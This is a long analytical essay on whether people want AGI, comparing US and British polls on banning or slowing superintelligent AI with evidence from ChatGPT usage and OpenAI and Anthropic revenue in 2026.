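The most direct recent question comes from another Bryson Gillette survey, of 1,000 registered American voters in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm described as "smarter than humans at nearly everything", with science, strategy and persuasion as examples. If companies did build it, 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The result can't show whether opposition has grown since 2025, because the earlier survey sampled all adults and let them answer "not until it is safe".

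Earlier that month, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI. He was the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The polling firm Data for Progress then asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported it, including 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans, while 25% opposed it.

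That 68% is hard to interpret because the bill combines a pause with a permanent ban. Someone who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both, so support for the ban alone could be higher or lower. The bill also defines superintelligent programs as able to resist human attempts to shut them down. Many people who would oppose such a machine might accept an equally intelligent one that humans could shut down.

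The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, about their support for several policies, and also had them choose between pairs of policies. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8% disagreed.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
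|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban would temporarily prohibit systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe. It drew 63% support when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. If the same people answered both questions, at least two thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over mandatory standards.

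However, the wording favored the standards by describing them as including guardrails to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons or from evading human control. Voters who doubt that anyone knows how to build such guardrails had no way to say so, and some might have chosen the ban if they had been told that the standards could fail.

### How much the sponsors and the wording matter

Most of these polls come from organisations that want limits on AI. BGR's *Brits Want To Ban 'Smarter-Than-Human' AI* names ControlAI, a nonprofit that focuses on AI risks, as the sponsor of the 2025 British poll. The Future of Life Institute also organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, one of the statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition was "strong public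 buy-in", so the institute had an obvious interest in a survey that found little of it.

Two polls with no such sponsor are a useful check.

| Poll | Who commissioned or published it | Result on AI smarter than humans |
|---|---|---|
| United States, September 2023 | AI Policy Institute | 63% want regulation to prevent it |
| United States, 2023 | Sentience Institute | 63% support a ban |
| Britain, December 2023 | YouGov | 60% uncomfortable with it |
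| Britain, early 2025 | ControlAI | 60% favour a ban |
| United States, autumn 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 64% say never, or not until it is safe |
| United States, September 2026 | Bryson Gillette | 58% oppose companies building it |

The polls by YouGov and Bryson Gillette gave 60% and 58%, only slightly below the 60% to 64% in the others. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, and being uncomfortable with something is milder than wanting to ban it. Still, the sponsors are very unlikely to have manufactured the majority. They have more influence over which questions get asked than over the answers. A company that wanted a more favorable headline could ask about developing AI to cure diseases, which 83% considered a good reason to develop it.

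Wording can matter more than sponsorship. People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. In the AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question asked about opposition instead. If the wording had made no difference, at most 29% could have opposed it, so the wording shifted the result by at least eight percentage points. Subtracting eight points from the AI Policy Institute's 82% would still leave about three quarters of voters against building smarter-than-human AI before companies can control it.

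Definitions also influence the answers, but the direction is less clear. Bryson Gillette told respondents that both kinds of AI were controversial, mentioning "many benefits" and "significant risks" for expert-level AI, and "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks" for superhuman AI. The wording is balanced, but "extreme" may have contributed to the higher share who wanted superhuman AI never to be developed. It can't be the whole explanation, because YouGov's British respondents were also less comfortable with more intelligent AI. AIMS had already found majority support for a ban without defining AGI.

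GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of research on public opinion, warns that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. All these polls are also American or British, so they don't show what people want in India or in China, whose companies make the best open-weight models.

### Indifference, opposition or conditional acceptance

None of the main questions let people say that they don't care. Respondents to the Bryson Gillette and AI Policy Institute polls could choose a position or say they weren't sure. Someone who has never thought about AGI will probably choose the cautious answer, because it sounds responsible and they give up nothing by choosing it.

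There may be many such people. Only about half of Bryson Gillette's sample had thought with any frequency about the long-term impact of AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, about 10% weren't sure whether companies should demonstrate control first, but 20% weren't sure when the only choices were a ban and no regulation. Epoch AI's figures also suggest that concern is shallow, since well under 1% of Americans named technology as the country's top problem at the end of 2025.

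But indifference can't explain why nearly twice as many people wanted superhuman AI never to be developed as wanted the same for expert-level AI. If people were just choosing whatever sounded cautious, the two numbers should have been about equal. Most people seem to have a real preference about AGI, though not a strong one. Pollsters could measure its strength by asking, for instance, whether people would accept a ten-year delay to new medicines in return for a ten-year delay to AGI.

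The public's view of AGI itself is best described as conditional acceptance. In the American survey of 2025, 57% chose an answer that would let expert-level AI go ahead, either now or after proof of safety, and only 17% said never. For superintelligence the figures were 50% and 30%, so outright opposition was much more common than for expert-level AI but still a minority view. Most Americans don't want companies to build AGI yet, but the survey contradicts critics who say that nobody wants it.

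Acceptance on these terms could amount to opposition for a long time, because there is no agreed standard for proving such a system safe. Respondents most often chose international scientific organisations and national regulators to decide whether and how to develop both kinds of AI, and technology companies came fourth. An AI company's own assurance that its system was under control would therefore probably not satisfy many of the people waiting for proof.

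## Reading polls on the pace of AI development

In the autumn of 2026, several large polls found that Americans who want AI to slow down far outnumber those who want it to speed up. The main questions asked about "AI" without mentioning AGI. One person may think of chatbots and another of driverless trucks, so the answers are only indirect evidence about demand for AGI. They also vary a great deal with the options pollsters offer.

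### The polls of September and October 2026

The polls followed alarming news about AI. According to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 8 to protest AI development he considered out of control. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, renewed calls to slow the race, with support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and President Trump called the risk of extinction a hoax.

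The first poll in the table is the American part of a survey that Public First ran in six countries for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American results, and Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* paraphrases the question. Details of the other polls come from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which reprints an ABC News report. All the margins of error are between two and three percentage points.

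| Poll | Dates in 2026 | American adults | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15 | 2,064 | Pause because AI is good enough now, or continue for "significant benefits"? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 | What should happen to AI development? | Slow down, with very few for a complete stop |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to September 20 | 1,277 | Would slowing down be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
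| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October 9–13 | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That coverage could have inflated support for caution, but it probably had little effect on the most quoted figure, AP-NORC's 64%. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar figure, 63%, from a survey in February, seven months before the resignation.

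### A way out of the question

Pew let people say that they weren't sure, and 16% did. Another 19% thought the pace was about right, and 2% thought it was too slow. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 27% chose "about right" in the AP-NORC poll, whose three answers add up to 99%. Compared with Pew's results, "about right" is eight points higher and "too slow" is six points higher, while "too fast" is almost the same.

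So people without a view apparently don't lean towards "too fast" when they have to choose. This is some evidence against the suspicion that people who have never thought about the subject just pick the cautious answer, both in these polls and in those on AGI. It isn't conclusive, because some people may have changed their minds between February and September.

The format matters much more for questions about good and harm. Ipsos ran both polls in the next table less than a month apart.

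| Poll | Negative | Positive | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | 39% | 11% | 50% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | 57% | 42% | 1% |

Half of the September sample were unsure or gave no answer, while almost everyone in the October sample gave an opinion. The positive share was 31 points higher in October, and the negative share was 18 points higher. If opinion hardly changed in those weeks, about 63% of the people who took no position in September (31 of 49 points) would call AI good for society when pressed. People with no firm opinion therefore seem to be more positive about AI than people with one.

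A poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in February and March supports this interpretation. In that poll, 42% were negative, 17% were positive, and 32% chose a middle option. The negative share is close to the 39% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Critics and supporters of AI can truthfully report very different shares of Americans who consider it a good thing, 11% and 42% respectively. Roughly four in ten Americans are firmly negative, far fewer are firmly positive, and the large group between them leans slightly towards AI.

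Strong feelings are much more common among the critics. In the October poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good.

The same poll asked whether AI was good or bad for the respondent personally, and 50% said good and 49% bad. At least 7% of the sample must therefore think that AI is good for them but bad for society. Someone might like having an assistant at work and still expect other people to lose their jobs because of AI, which 65% considered a high risk. The personal question is more relevant to demand, since people buy things for themselves, but the question about society probably matters more for a vote on AI policy.

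### Naming a benefit or a rival

Reuters/Ipsos asked about slowing AI development without mentioning what people might lose, and 13% were opposed. A few days earlier, Public First had asked about a pause and linked the alternative to "significant benefits". Opposition in that poll was 31%, though support was only seven points lower than in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. A pause is also stricter than a slowdown, so the mention of benefits can't explain the whole difference.

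Large majorities still favor caution when other questions mention benefits. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% of respondents in the 2025 Axios Harris poll wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted speed even if that led to mistakes. But "breakthroughs" is abstract, and few people will endorse mistakes. A question about a delayed cancer drug would be a harder test of support for caution, since people seem to view AI more favorably in medicine than in other uses. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that more Americans saw harm than good from AI in daily life and education, but that they were divided about health care.

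Questions that name China give results that look contradictory. CBS News found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China. But when Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% prioritized safe and responsible development and 23% prioritized staying ahead of the world. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a similar split from December 2025, when eight in ten voters favored a careful approach and two in ten favored rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

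The formats explain most of this. CBS let people say they wanted both things, while respondents to the other two polls were asked which matters more. "Safely and responsibly" is also an easy option to choose because it mentions no drawback. Some pollsters do mention one. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) still found a majority for stricter rules that might cause America to lose its lead, but that majority looks less secure in other surveys.

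France offers the cleanest comparison because Public First asked the same 2,094 people both questions. Clubic reports that 48.3% wanted a pause and 33.4% wanted to continue. Asked whether France should accept falling behind in return for safer AI, 42.6% said yes and 40.2% said no. Half of French men said no, compared with only 31% of women. In Britain, support hardly differed between the two questions, with about 51% wanting a pause and about 53% willing to accept falling behind.

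Raising the Chinese threat during an interview can also change people's minds, at least for the rest of the interview. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people about the pace of AI development, had them consider China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. Support for policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, a big change for one argument, though two thirds still chose something else.

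An American can consistently want a slowdown and a lead over China, because an agreement that slowed both countries would provide both. But in the same survey, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep such an agreement. Many people may therefore want a combination they don't believe is available, and none of these polls shows which of the two they would give up.

### The trend since 2023

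Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that in a July 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, 72% preferred slowing AI development down and 8% preferred speeding it up. In September 2026, Reuters/Ipsos found 55% and 13%. The two polls asked different questions, which could account for the apparent softening, since the differences between formats above are at least as large.

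Questions that pollsters repeat are a better guide. Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The excited share was 11% in August 2024, 10% in June 2025 and 9% in June 2026. The concerned share rose from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026. Each change is about the size of the margin of error. Fox News, which asks about worry instead, found 63% extremely or very worried in December 2025, up seven points in two years.

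Gallup (2026), in its survey with Bentley University, found instead that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. The survey covers AI's overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs, so people may have become more comfortable with AI at work while worrying more about where it was heading. None of these series shows a dramatic change, even though AI changed enormously over the same years. So far, there is little evidence that better models will win the public over or that the public will suddenly revolt.

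Small changes between polls are not worth interpreting. According to YouGov (2026), 71% of Americans thought in early May that AI was advancing too fast. Three weeks later, with slightly different wording, the figure was 71% among Democrats, 66% among Republicans and 59% among independents, so the overall share must have been below 71%, though nothing obvious had happened to make people calmer.

### Countries with warmer opinions

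Americans and Europeans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on surveys from more than 30 countries and finds that in most of those countries, a majority thinks AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Southeast Asians are consistently the most optimistic and have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI.

Data from China show the same trust. In a 2023 study by the consultancy KPMG, cited by Axios, 86% of people in China were confident that their government could regulate AI, compared with 70% in India, 60% in Singapore, 49% in the United States and 45% in Britain. These figures don't measure whether Chinese people want AGI or like the pace of development, and some may hesitate to criticise their government to a pollster.

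The pattern suggests one reason why so many Americans say "too fast". In the October poll, two thirds said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, and about half trusted neither party to handle it. Someone who thinks nobody competent is in charge may reasonably want AI development to go slower, but might accept the same pace under better supervision. A comparison between a few countries can't establish this, because they also differ in wealth, age and experience of new technology. But the comparison is a good reason not to treat American polls as a measure of what the rest of the world wants.

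### From "too fast" to "not wanted"

People who say AI is developing too fast can hold different views about AGI: some want it in 2040 instead of 2030, some want it only under strict control, and some never want it. The answer may also express little more than surprise, since Quinnipiac found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected.

Many people who worry about AI aren't thinking about AGI. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) reports that 57% of US adults rated AI's risks to society as high. Pew asked this group to give their main reason in their own words. The most common answer, from 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy. Another 18% mentioned damage to accurate information. Only 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI, which comes to about 10% of all adults.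 Loss of control has had far more attention since then, so the share is probably higher now. Still, a teacher who wants AI to slow down because pupils no longer write their own essays has not expressed a view on AGI.

The Politico poll therefore supports the claim that there is little demand for AGI better than AP-NORC's 64% does. It asked whether AI is good enough now, which is much closer to asking whether people want more capable AI. Even with "significant benefits" on offer, only about a third of Americans chose to continue. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports similar results elsewhere, with 45.1% to 50.8% in each of the six countries wanting a pause and 30.6% to 39.8% wanting to go on. In every 2026 poll that offered the answer, between 1% and 8% of Americans said AI's progress was too slow. That share should be larger if many people were waiting impatiently for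 AGI.

Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, argues that people's fear of AI exceeds their experience with it. Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026) reports his argument, which rests on the finding that a third of the Politico poll's respondents had never or hardly ever used AI. If he is right, opinion should improve as people get to know the technology. Annenberg's results offer only modest support for this, since even heavy users were more often negative about AI (34%) than positive (23%). Among people who don't use AI, 46% were negative and 11% positive. Experience seems to improve opinion, or perhaps people who like AI use it more. Young people's views also fit his argument poorly. Fox News found voters under 30 three times as likely to use AI monthly as those over 65, but in the October poll 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, more than in any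 older group.

A more serious flaw in the Politico question is that its first option combines two opinions. Someone who thinks today's AI is far from good enough, but wants a pause until it is safer, can choose a pause only by agreeing that it is good enough. The 48% is therefore an upper estimate of the share of Americans who want a pause because they are content with present AI. It is also not a majority, although some news reports called it one. A forecaster would learn much more from two separate questions, which would be easy to ask.

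The best evidence against the critics comes from polls that asked whether AI should be developed at all. CBS News found very few people who wanted to stop it completely, partly because most expect medical and scientific breakthroughs. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, and 35.6% agreed that not creating it would be irresponsible, a much stronger position than tolerating AI. European surveys have found similar views. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a nine-country study in which people used AI, saw its benefits and wanted rules, not bans. Elena Simperl of King's College London says that the British public wants AI done better, not slower (Greenberg, in *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI*). The evidence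 supports "better" well, but "not slower" is hard to reconcile with the half of Britons who chose a pause.

A supporter of AGI can argue that these answers show indirect demand for it, because people want new treatments and a lead over China, and more capable AI is a plausible way to get both. That is a fair inference about what they want from AI, but a specialised system for designing drugs might satisfy many of them as well as AGI would. Judging by these polls, most Americans want AI development to continue, but more slowly and under firmer control, and few are eager for much more capable AI soon.

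Few people make AI a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Only about 2% did both, while 25% thought extinction likely but ranked other issues higher. The results would look the same whether these voters don't care, as the title says, or feel resigned. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, but also said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

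## Measuring demand by what people use and pay for

In polls, many more people want AI to slow down than to speed up, yet more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week and over 100 million pay for it. This is strong evidence that people want today's AI. It is evidence of demand for AGI only if buyers keep moving to more capable models, and it is weaker evidence where people use AI because their employer chose it or because it was on by default.

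### Users and paying users

OpenAI gave both figures on December 2, 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). About one weekly user in 12 therefore pays. In February, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users, over 50 million consumer subscribers and over 9 million paying business users, or about one payer for every 15 users. Since then the number of payers has grown by about 70% and the number of users by a third. (Comparing February's 50 million with December's 100 million suggests a doubling, but only the December figure includes business accounts.)

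Weekly user counts don't distinguish someone who asks a single question from a programmer who runs agents all day. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that in July 2025 about 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each. More than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work. Nearly 80% of conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing, and only about 4% of messages concerned programming. The study covers consumer accounts and predates most of today's agents, so it provides little evidence of how companies use AI now.

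Many people still don't use chatbots. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but was still just short in mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). In Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026), Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm eMarketer, says most American internet users don't use a chatbot in any given month.

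### Who provides the revenue

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue reached $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Annualised revenue extrapolates recent revenue over 12 months, and the two companies calculate it differently. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its own share. Investors who applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI overestimated its annualised revenue by $20 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). But third-quarter results support the combined estimate. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and OpenAI's was $10 billion. Together, that comes to about $108 billion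 a year.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November that half of the company's revenue comes from businesses and half from consumers. 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026) reports that she also said business revenue had doubled in a quarter, while total revenue grew by nearly 50% to $10 billion. Business revenue must therefore have risen from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion and consumer revenue from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion, which means businesses supplied three quarters of the growth.

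Anthropic doesn't report business and consumer revenue separately. Digiday reports that customers who pay by usage provided $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, and subscriptions provided the rest. Companies buy subscriptions too, so consumers probably provide less than a fifth. If that held in the third quarter, consumers paid the two companies at most about $8.3 billion of their combined $27 billion, and businesses paid more than two thirds. Businesses buy AI to make or do something else, so most of this revenue is derived demand.

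Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). A large customer may be passing on demand from its own users, since a company that builds Claude into an app pays for its users' use of Claude. Some of the demand comes from the AI industry itself. According to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue came from companies that were breaking its rules, and OnlyCFO thinks most of them were using Claude to improve their own models.

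OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Its revenue covered less than half of its costs, and nobody knows how many customers would stay if it raised prices enough to cover the rest. That doubt hardly applies to Anthropic, which had an operating loss of only $567 million on revenue of nearly $17 billion.

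### Use that people didn't choose

A reader commenting on *Who Asked For This?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, describes a new policy at work that begins "AI is not optional. You must be using it," but doesn't specify what employees should use it for. Software makers also make the choice for people. OpenAI's agents, called dots, are on by default for its largest business customers and cost them nothing extra until January 13, 2027, Mediasat reports. Whether companies keep dots after that date will be better evidence of demand than the number of employees who have one now.

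Friedman, in *No, People Don’t Want More AI In Their Life*, argues from a designer's experience that people don't ask for AI features, have to switch between more tools because of them, and often stop using them. He gives no figures for the last claim. It is plausible for a button that a company adds to its spreadsheet program, but less so for ChatGPT, which people mostly seek out. Willison (2025) quotes the technology writer Anil Dash, who agrees with nearly every common criticism of AI. Dash accepts that much of AI's adoption happens because companies bundle it by default, but points out that AI apps top almost every app store because individuals choose to download them.

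When employers require workers to use AI, that use is evidence of demand from the employers, who pay for it, but not from the workers. The author and activist Cory Doctorow thinks employers have been fooled. In *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026), he describes a bubble that depends on convincing bosses to replace workers with systems that can't do their jobs. If that fully explained employers' spending, disappointed companies should be cutting back by now.

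So far customers are spending more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that customers who were already paying a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much. The measure counts customers who left as spending nothing, and it excludes people on individual plans. Because it is an average, growth at one very large customer can offset thousands of small cancellations. OnlyCFO, which writes for finance chiefs, doubts that most of these companies have seen their own revenue or costs improve enough to justify the bills. Customers may also need more than a year to discover that a big purchase was a mistake, so Doctorow could still be right about many of them.

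The heavy spending is mostly on coding. Employers spend less than $75 a month on average for each office worker who uses Claude for other things, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). That is more than companies pay for most office software, but far less than they would pay for something that did an employee's job.

### Whether buyers move to more capable models

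Customers mostly switch when a better AI model comes out, which suggests they weren't content with the one they had. Models released in the six months to the end of September brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to the company's prospectus, which OnlyCFO quotes.

This is the most direct evidence of demand for capability, but it has two weaknesses. Some customers had to move because Anthropic switches off older models, as Rijo notes, though that can't explain the whole 80% unless Anthropic retires models within months of releasing them. The more serious weakness is that a new model is often cheaper for the same work as well as more capable. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5 did. Someone who moves to a new model to save money wants the old capability at a lower price.

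In August, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that some customers were choosing cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model. Anthropic warned investors that customers might switch to cheaper or open-source models, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Most buyers probably look for the cheapest model that is good enough for a particular job. They will pay for more capability when it makes a new job possible.

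That happened around the end of 2025. Anthropic had been selling its coding agent, Claude Code, since February of that year. In November it released Opus 4.5, and its quarterly revenue growth rose from 48% in the last three months of 2025 to 132% in the first three of 2026. Digiday reports that the prospectus lists the new model among the reasons. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a critical threshold at about that time, and compare it with the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022, when its main product was access to GPT-3, and reached an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023. The coding example shows the effect of a better model more clearly, because ChatGPT also made the model much easier to use.

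Revenue growth has slowed since the spring. The table gives revenue in billions of dollars. Anthropic's figures for the first two quarters come from Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), and OpenAI's are calculated from the growth rates that 东方财富网 reports.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Together | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 5.7 | 10.4 | |
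| Second | 11.6 | 6.7 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Third | 17.0 | 10.0 | 27.0 | 48% |

Understanding AI suggests that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may be close to saturation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi instead blames the slower growth on the models. He says users disliked three successive versions of Opus while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and he expects growth to recover now that Opus 5.5 is out. OpenAI's results fit this explanation better than saturation, since its growth rose from 18% in the second quarter to nearly 50% in the third. But Astra came out on September 3, so it could have affected only the last four weeks of the quarter, and OpenAI had also cut prices. Even the slower combined rate would multiply revenue 4.7 times in a year, about as fast as in 2025. The fourth-quarter results will be a good test of Zvi's explanation.

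Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the combined AI revenue of the six leading Chinese firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, although China makes the best open-weight models, which are only months behind. This revenue gap must overstate the premium buyers will pay for a lead of a few months, because anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer, and some Western companies avoid Chinese suppliers whatever the quality.

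All this is good evidence of derived demand for more capable AI, especially in programming, but it is less clear how far that demand extends. You and Bye ask whether each new level of capability will attract new customers or whether the market will become saturated. They expect that even if AI stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would keep growing for a while as more people adopted what already exists, so rising revenue alone isn't enough to settle the question.

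### "Nobody asked for this"

In April 2026 Elizabeth Lopatto published an essay in The Verge arguing that Silicon Valley has forgotten what normal people want. Newser's *The People Giving Us AI Don't Know What We Actually Want* (2026) summarises it, and Newport quotes it at length. Lopatto says technology companies used to look for a need and fill it, but after the financial crisis founders decided that they should invent the future and customers should go along with it. They moved from NFTs (tradable digital certificates) to the metaverse and then to large language models. She thinks they built none of these to solve a real problem. She also says normal people aren't desperate to automate every part of their lives.

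Newport agrees with most of this but thinks language models are clearly the most useful of the three. He says that most people use ChatGPT as a wordier Google, and that it has probably improved their lives less than the iPod did. He wants AI companies to leave people alone until those companies have a product that makes a noticeable difference.

Lopatto's comparison with NFTs and the metaverse was hard to defend even when she made it, because ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users and neither of the others ever had nearly as many. Her point about motives is irrelevant to demand, since a company that only wants to enrich its investors can still sell something people like. Newport's milder claim is more plausible. It fits the usage study, in which requests for information and advice were far more common than programming, and the fact that eleven out of twelve users don't pay.

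Miessler replies that people ask for inventions by complaining about problems, and he points out that hundreds of millions of people have no doctor to ask a basic question and nobody to talk to when they are lonely. He also denies that marketing explains AI's growth. Anthropic's spending supports him in that company's case, since it spent $147 million on advertising in 2025, about 3% of its revenue. But media coverage can create interest too. Newport complains that people constantly hear about AI without looking for it, and the companies pay nothing for most of that coverage.

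Critics often ask instead for more capable AI. Friedman says people want fast, dependable tools that take over boring work and leave them the interesting parts. Present AI can't do that reliably, so people have to check its output line by line. A reader of Newport's post had no use for an agent that puts school events in a calendar but would happily accept one that had dinner ready every night, which would take a far better machine than any now on sale. Neither of them is asking for AGI, and Friedman would probably hate a machine that took over the interesting work too. But a developer could reasonably treat both requests as reasons to keep improving its models.

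Two other readers argued about whether anyone had asked for the iPod. One wrote that no consumer was demanding a thousand songs in their pocket. The other replied that they had wanted exactly that, after years of rewinding tapes and carrying a five-disc CD player. Both can be right, because people had asked for easier access to their music without describing the device. Almost any product matches some earlier request if the request is vague enough, so such requests are a poor way to predict whether a product will sell.

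### Mobile phones and the Picturephone

The American telephone company AT&T underestimated demand for mobile phones. Around 1980 it asked the consultancy McKinsey how many there would be by 2000. Phones were then heavy and expensive, with short-lived batteries and patchy coverage, and McKinsey estimated about 900,000. By 2000 more than 100 million Americans had one. AT&T largely stayed out of the business at first, then paid over $11 billion in 1994 to buy its way in.

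A decade before that forecast, AT&T was just as wrong about the Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and a small screen. It showed the device at the 1964 World's Fair in New York and began selling the service in Pittsburgh in 1970, for $160 a month. The company expected a million sets to be in use by 1980, but it never had more than a few hundred subscribers.

Mobile phones support Miessler's argument that a lack of requests doesn't show a lack of demand. The Picturephone is a problem for the other half of his argument, which treats complaints as evidence of demand. People had long complained about being far from their families, and a video telephone was an obvious answer, but they wouldn't buy the Picturephone because it was expensive and could call hardly anybody. A complaint shows that a problem exists, but not that people will accept a particular solution at a particular price. Video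 calls became popular decades later, once they were nearly free on devices that people already owned.

In both cases only sales showed how much demand there was. Chatbots have been on sale for four years, and their sales show strong demand. AGI hasn't been sold yet, and today's chatbot sales are only an indirect guide to demand for it. The companies can't infer that everybody would buy AGI, and the sceptics can't infer from polls that nobody would, since McKinsey's pessimism about mobile phones looked reasonable too.

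Such comparisons are also limited. Someone who disliked mobile phones in 1990 could simply not buy one, but a person who dislikes AGI can't avoid its effects by cancelling a subscription, because an employer or a competitor may use it anyway. Doctorow thinks a machine's abilities matter less than "who the machine does it for and who the machine does it to", but sales figures reflect only the wishes of the first group.

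### Which claims the behaviour refutes

People do use and buy the products that lead to AGI. Even if half of ChatGPT's weekly users had it forced on them, which is surely too high an estimate, 600 million would still be using it by choice, and companies that have used Claude for a year now spend far more on it than they did at first. It may still be true that most individuals don't value AI enough to pay for it, but that matters less than it seems to, because businesses already provide most of the money.

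People's spending on today's AI assistants is very weak evidence against the claim that they don't want AGI. In October's ABC News poll, at least 7% of Americans considered AI good for themselves but bad for society, and such a person might well pay $20 a month for ChatGPT and vote to stop AGI. The spending does weaken the version of the claim that says people see no use for more capable AI, since programmers and their employers plainly do. But their current subscriptions don't show whether they would still want it once it could replace the programmers.

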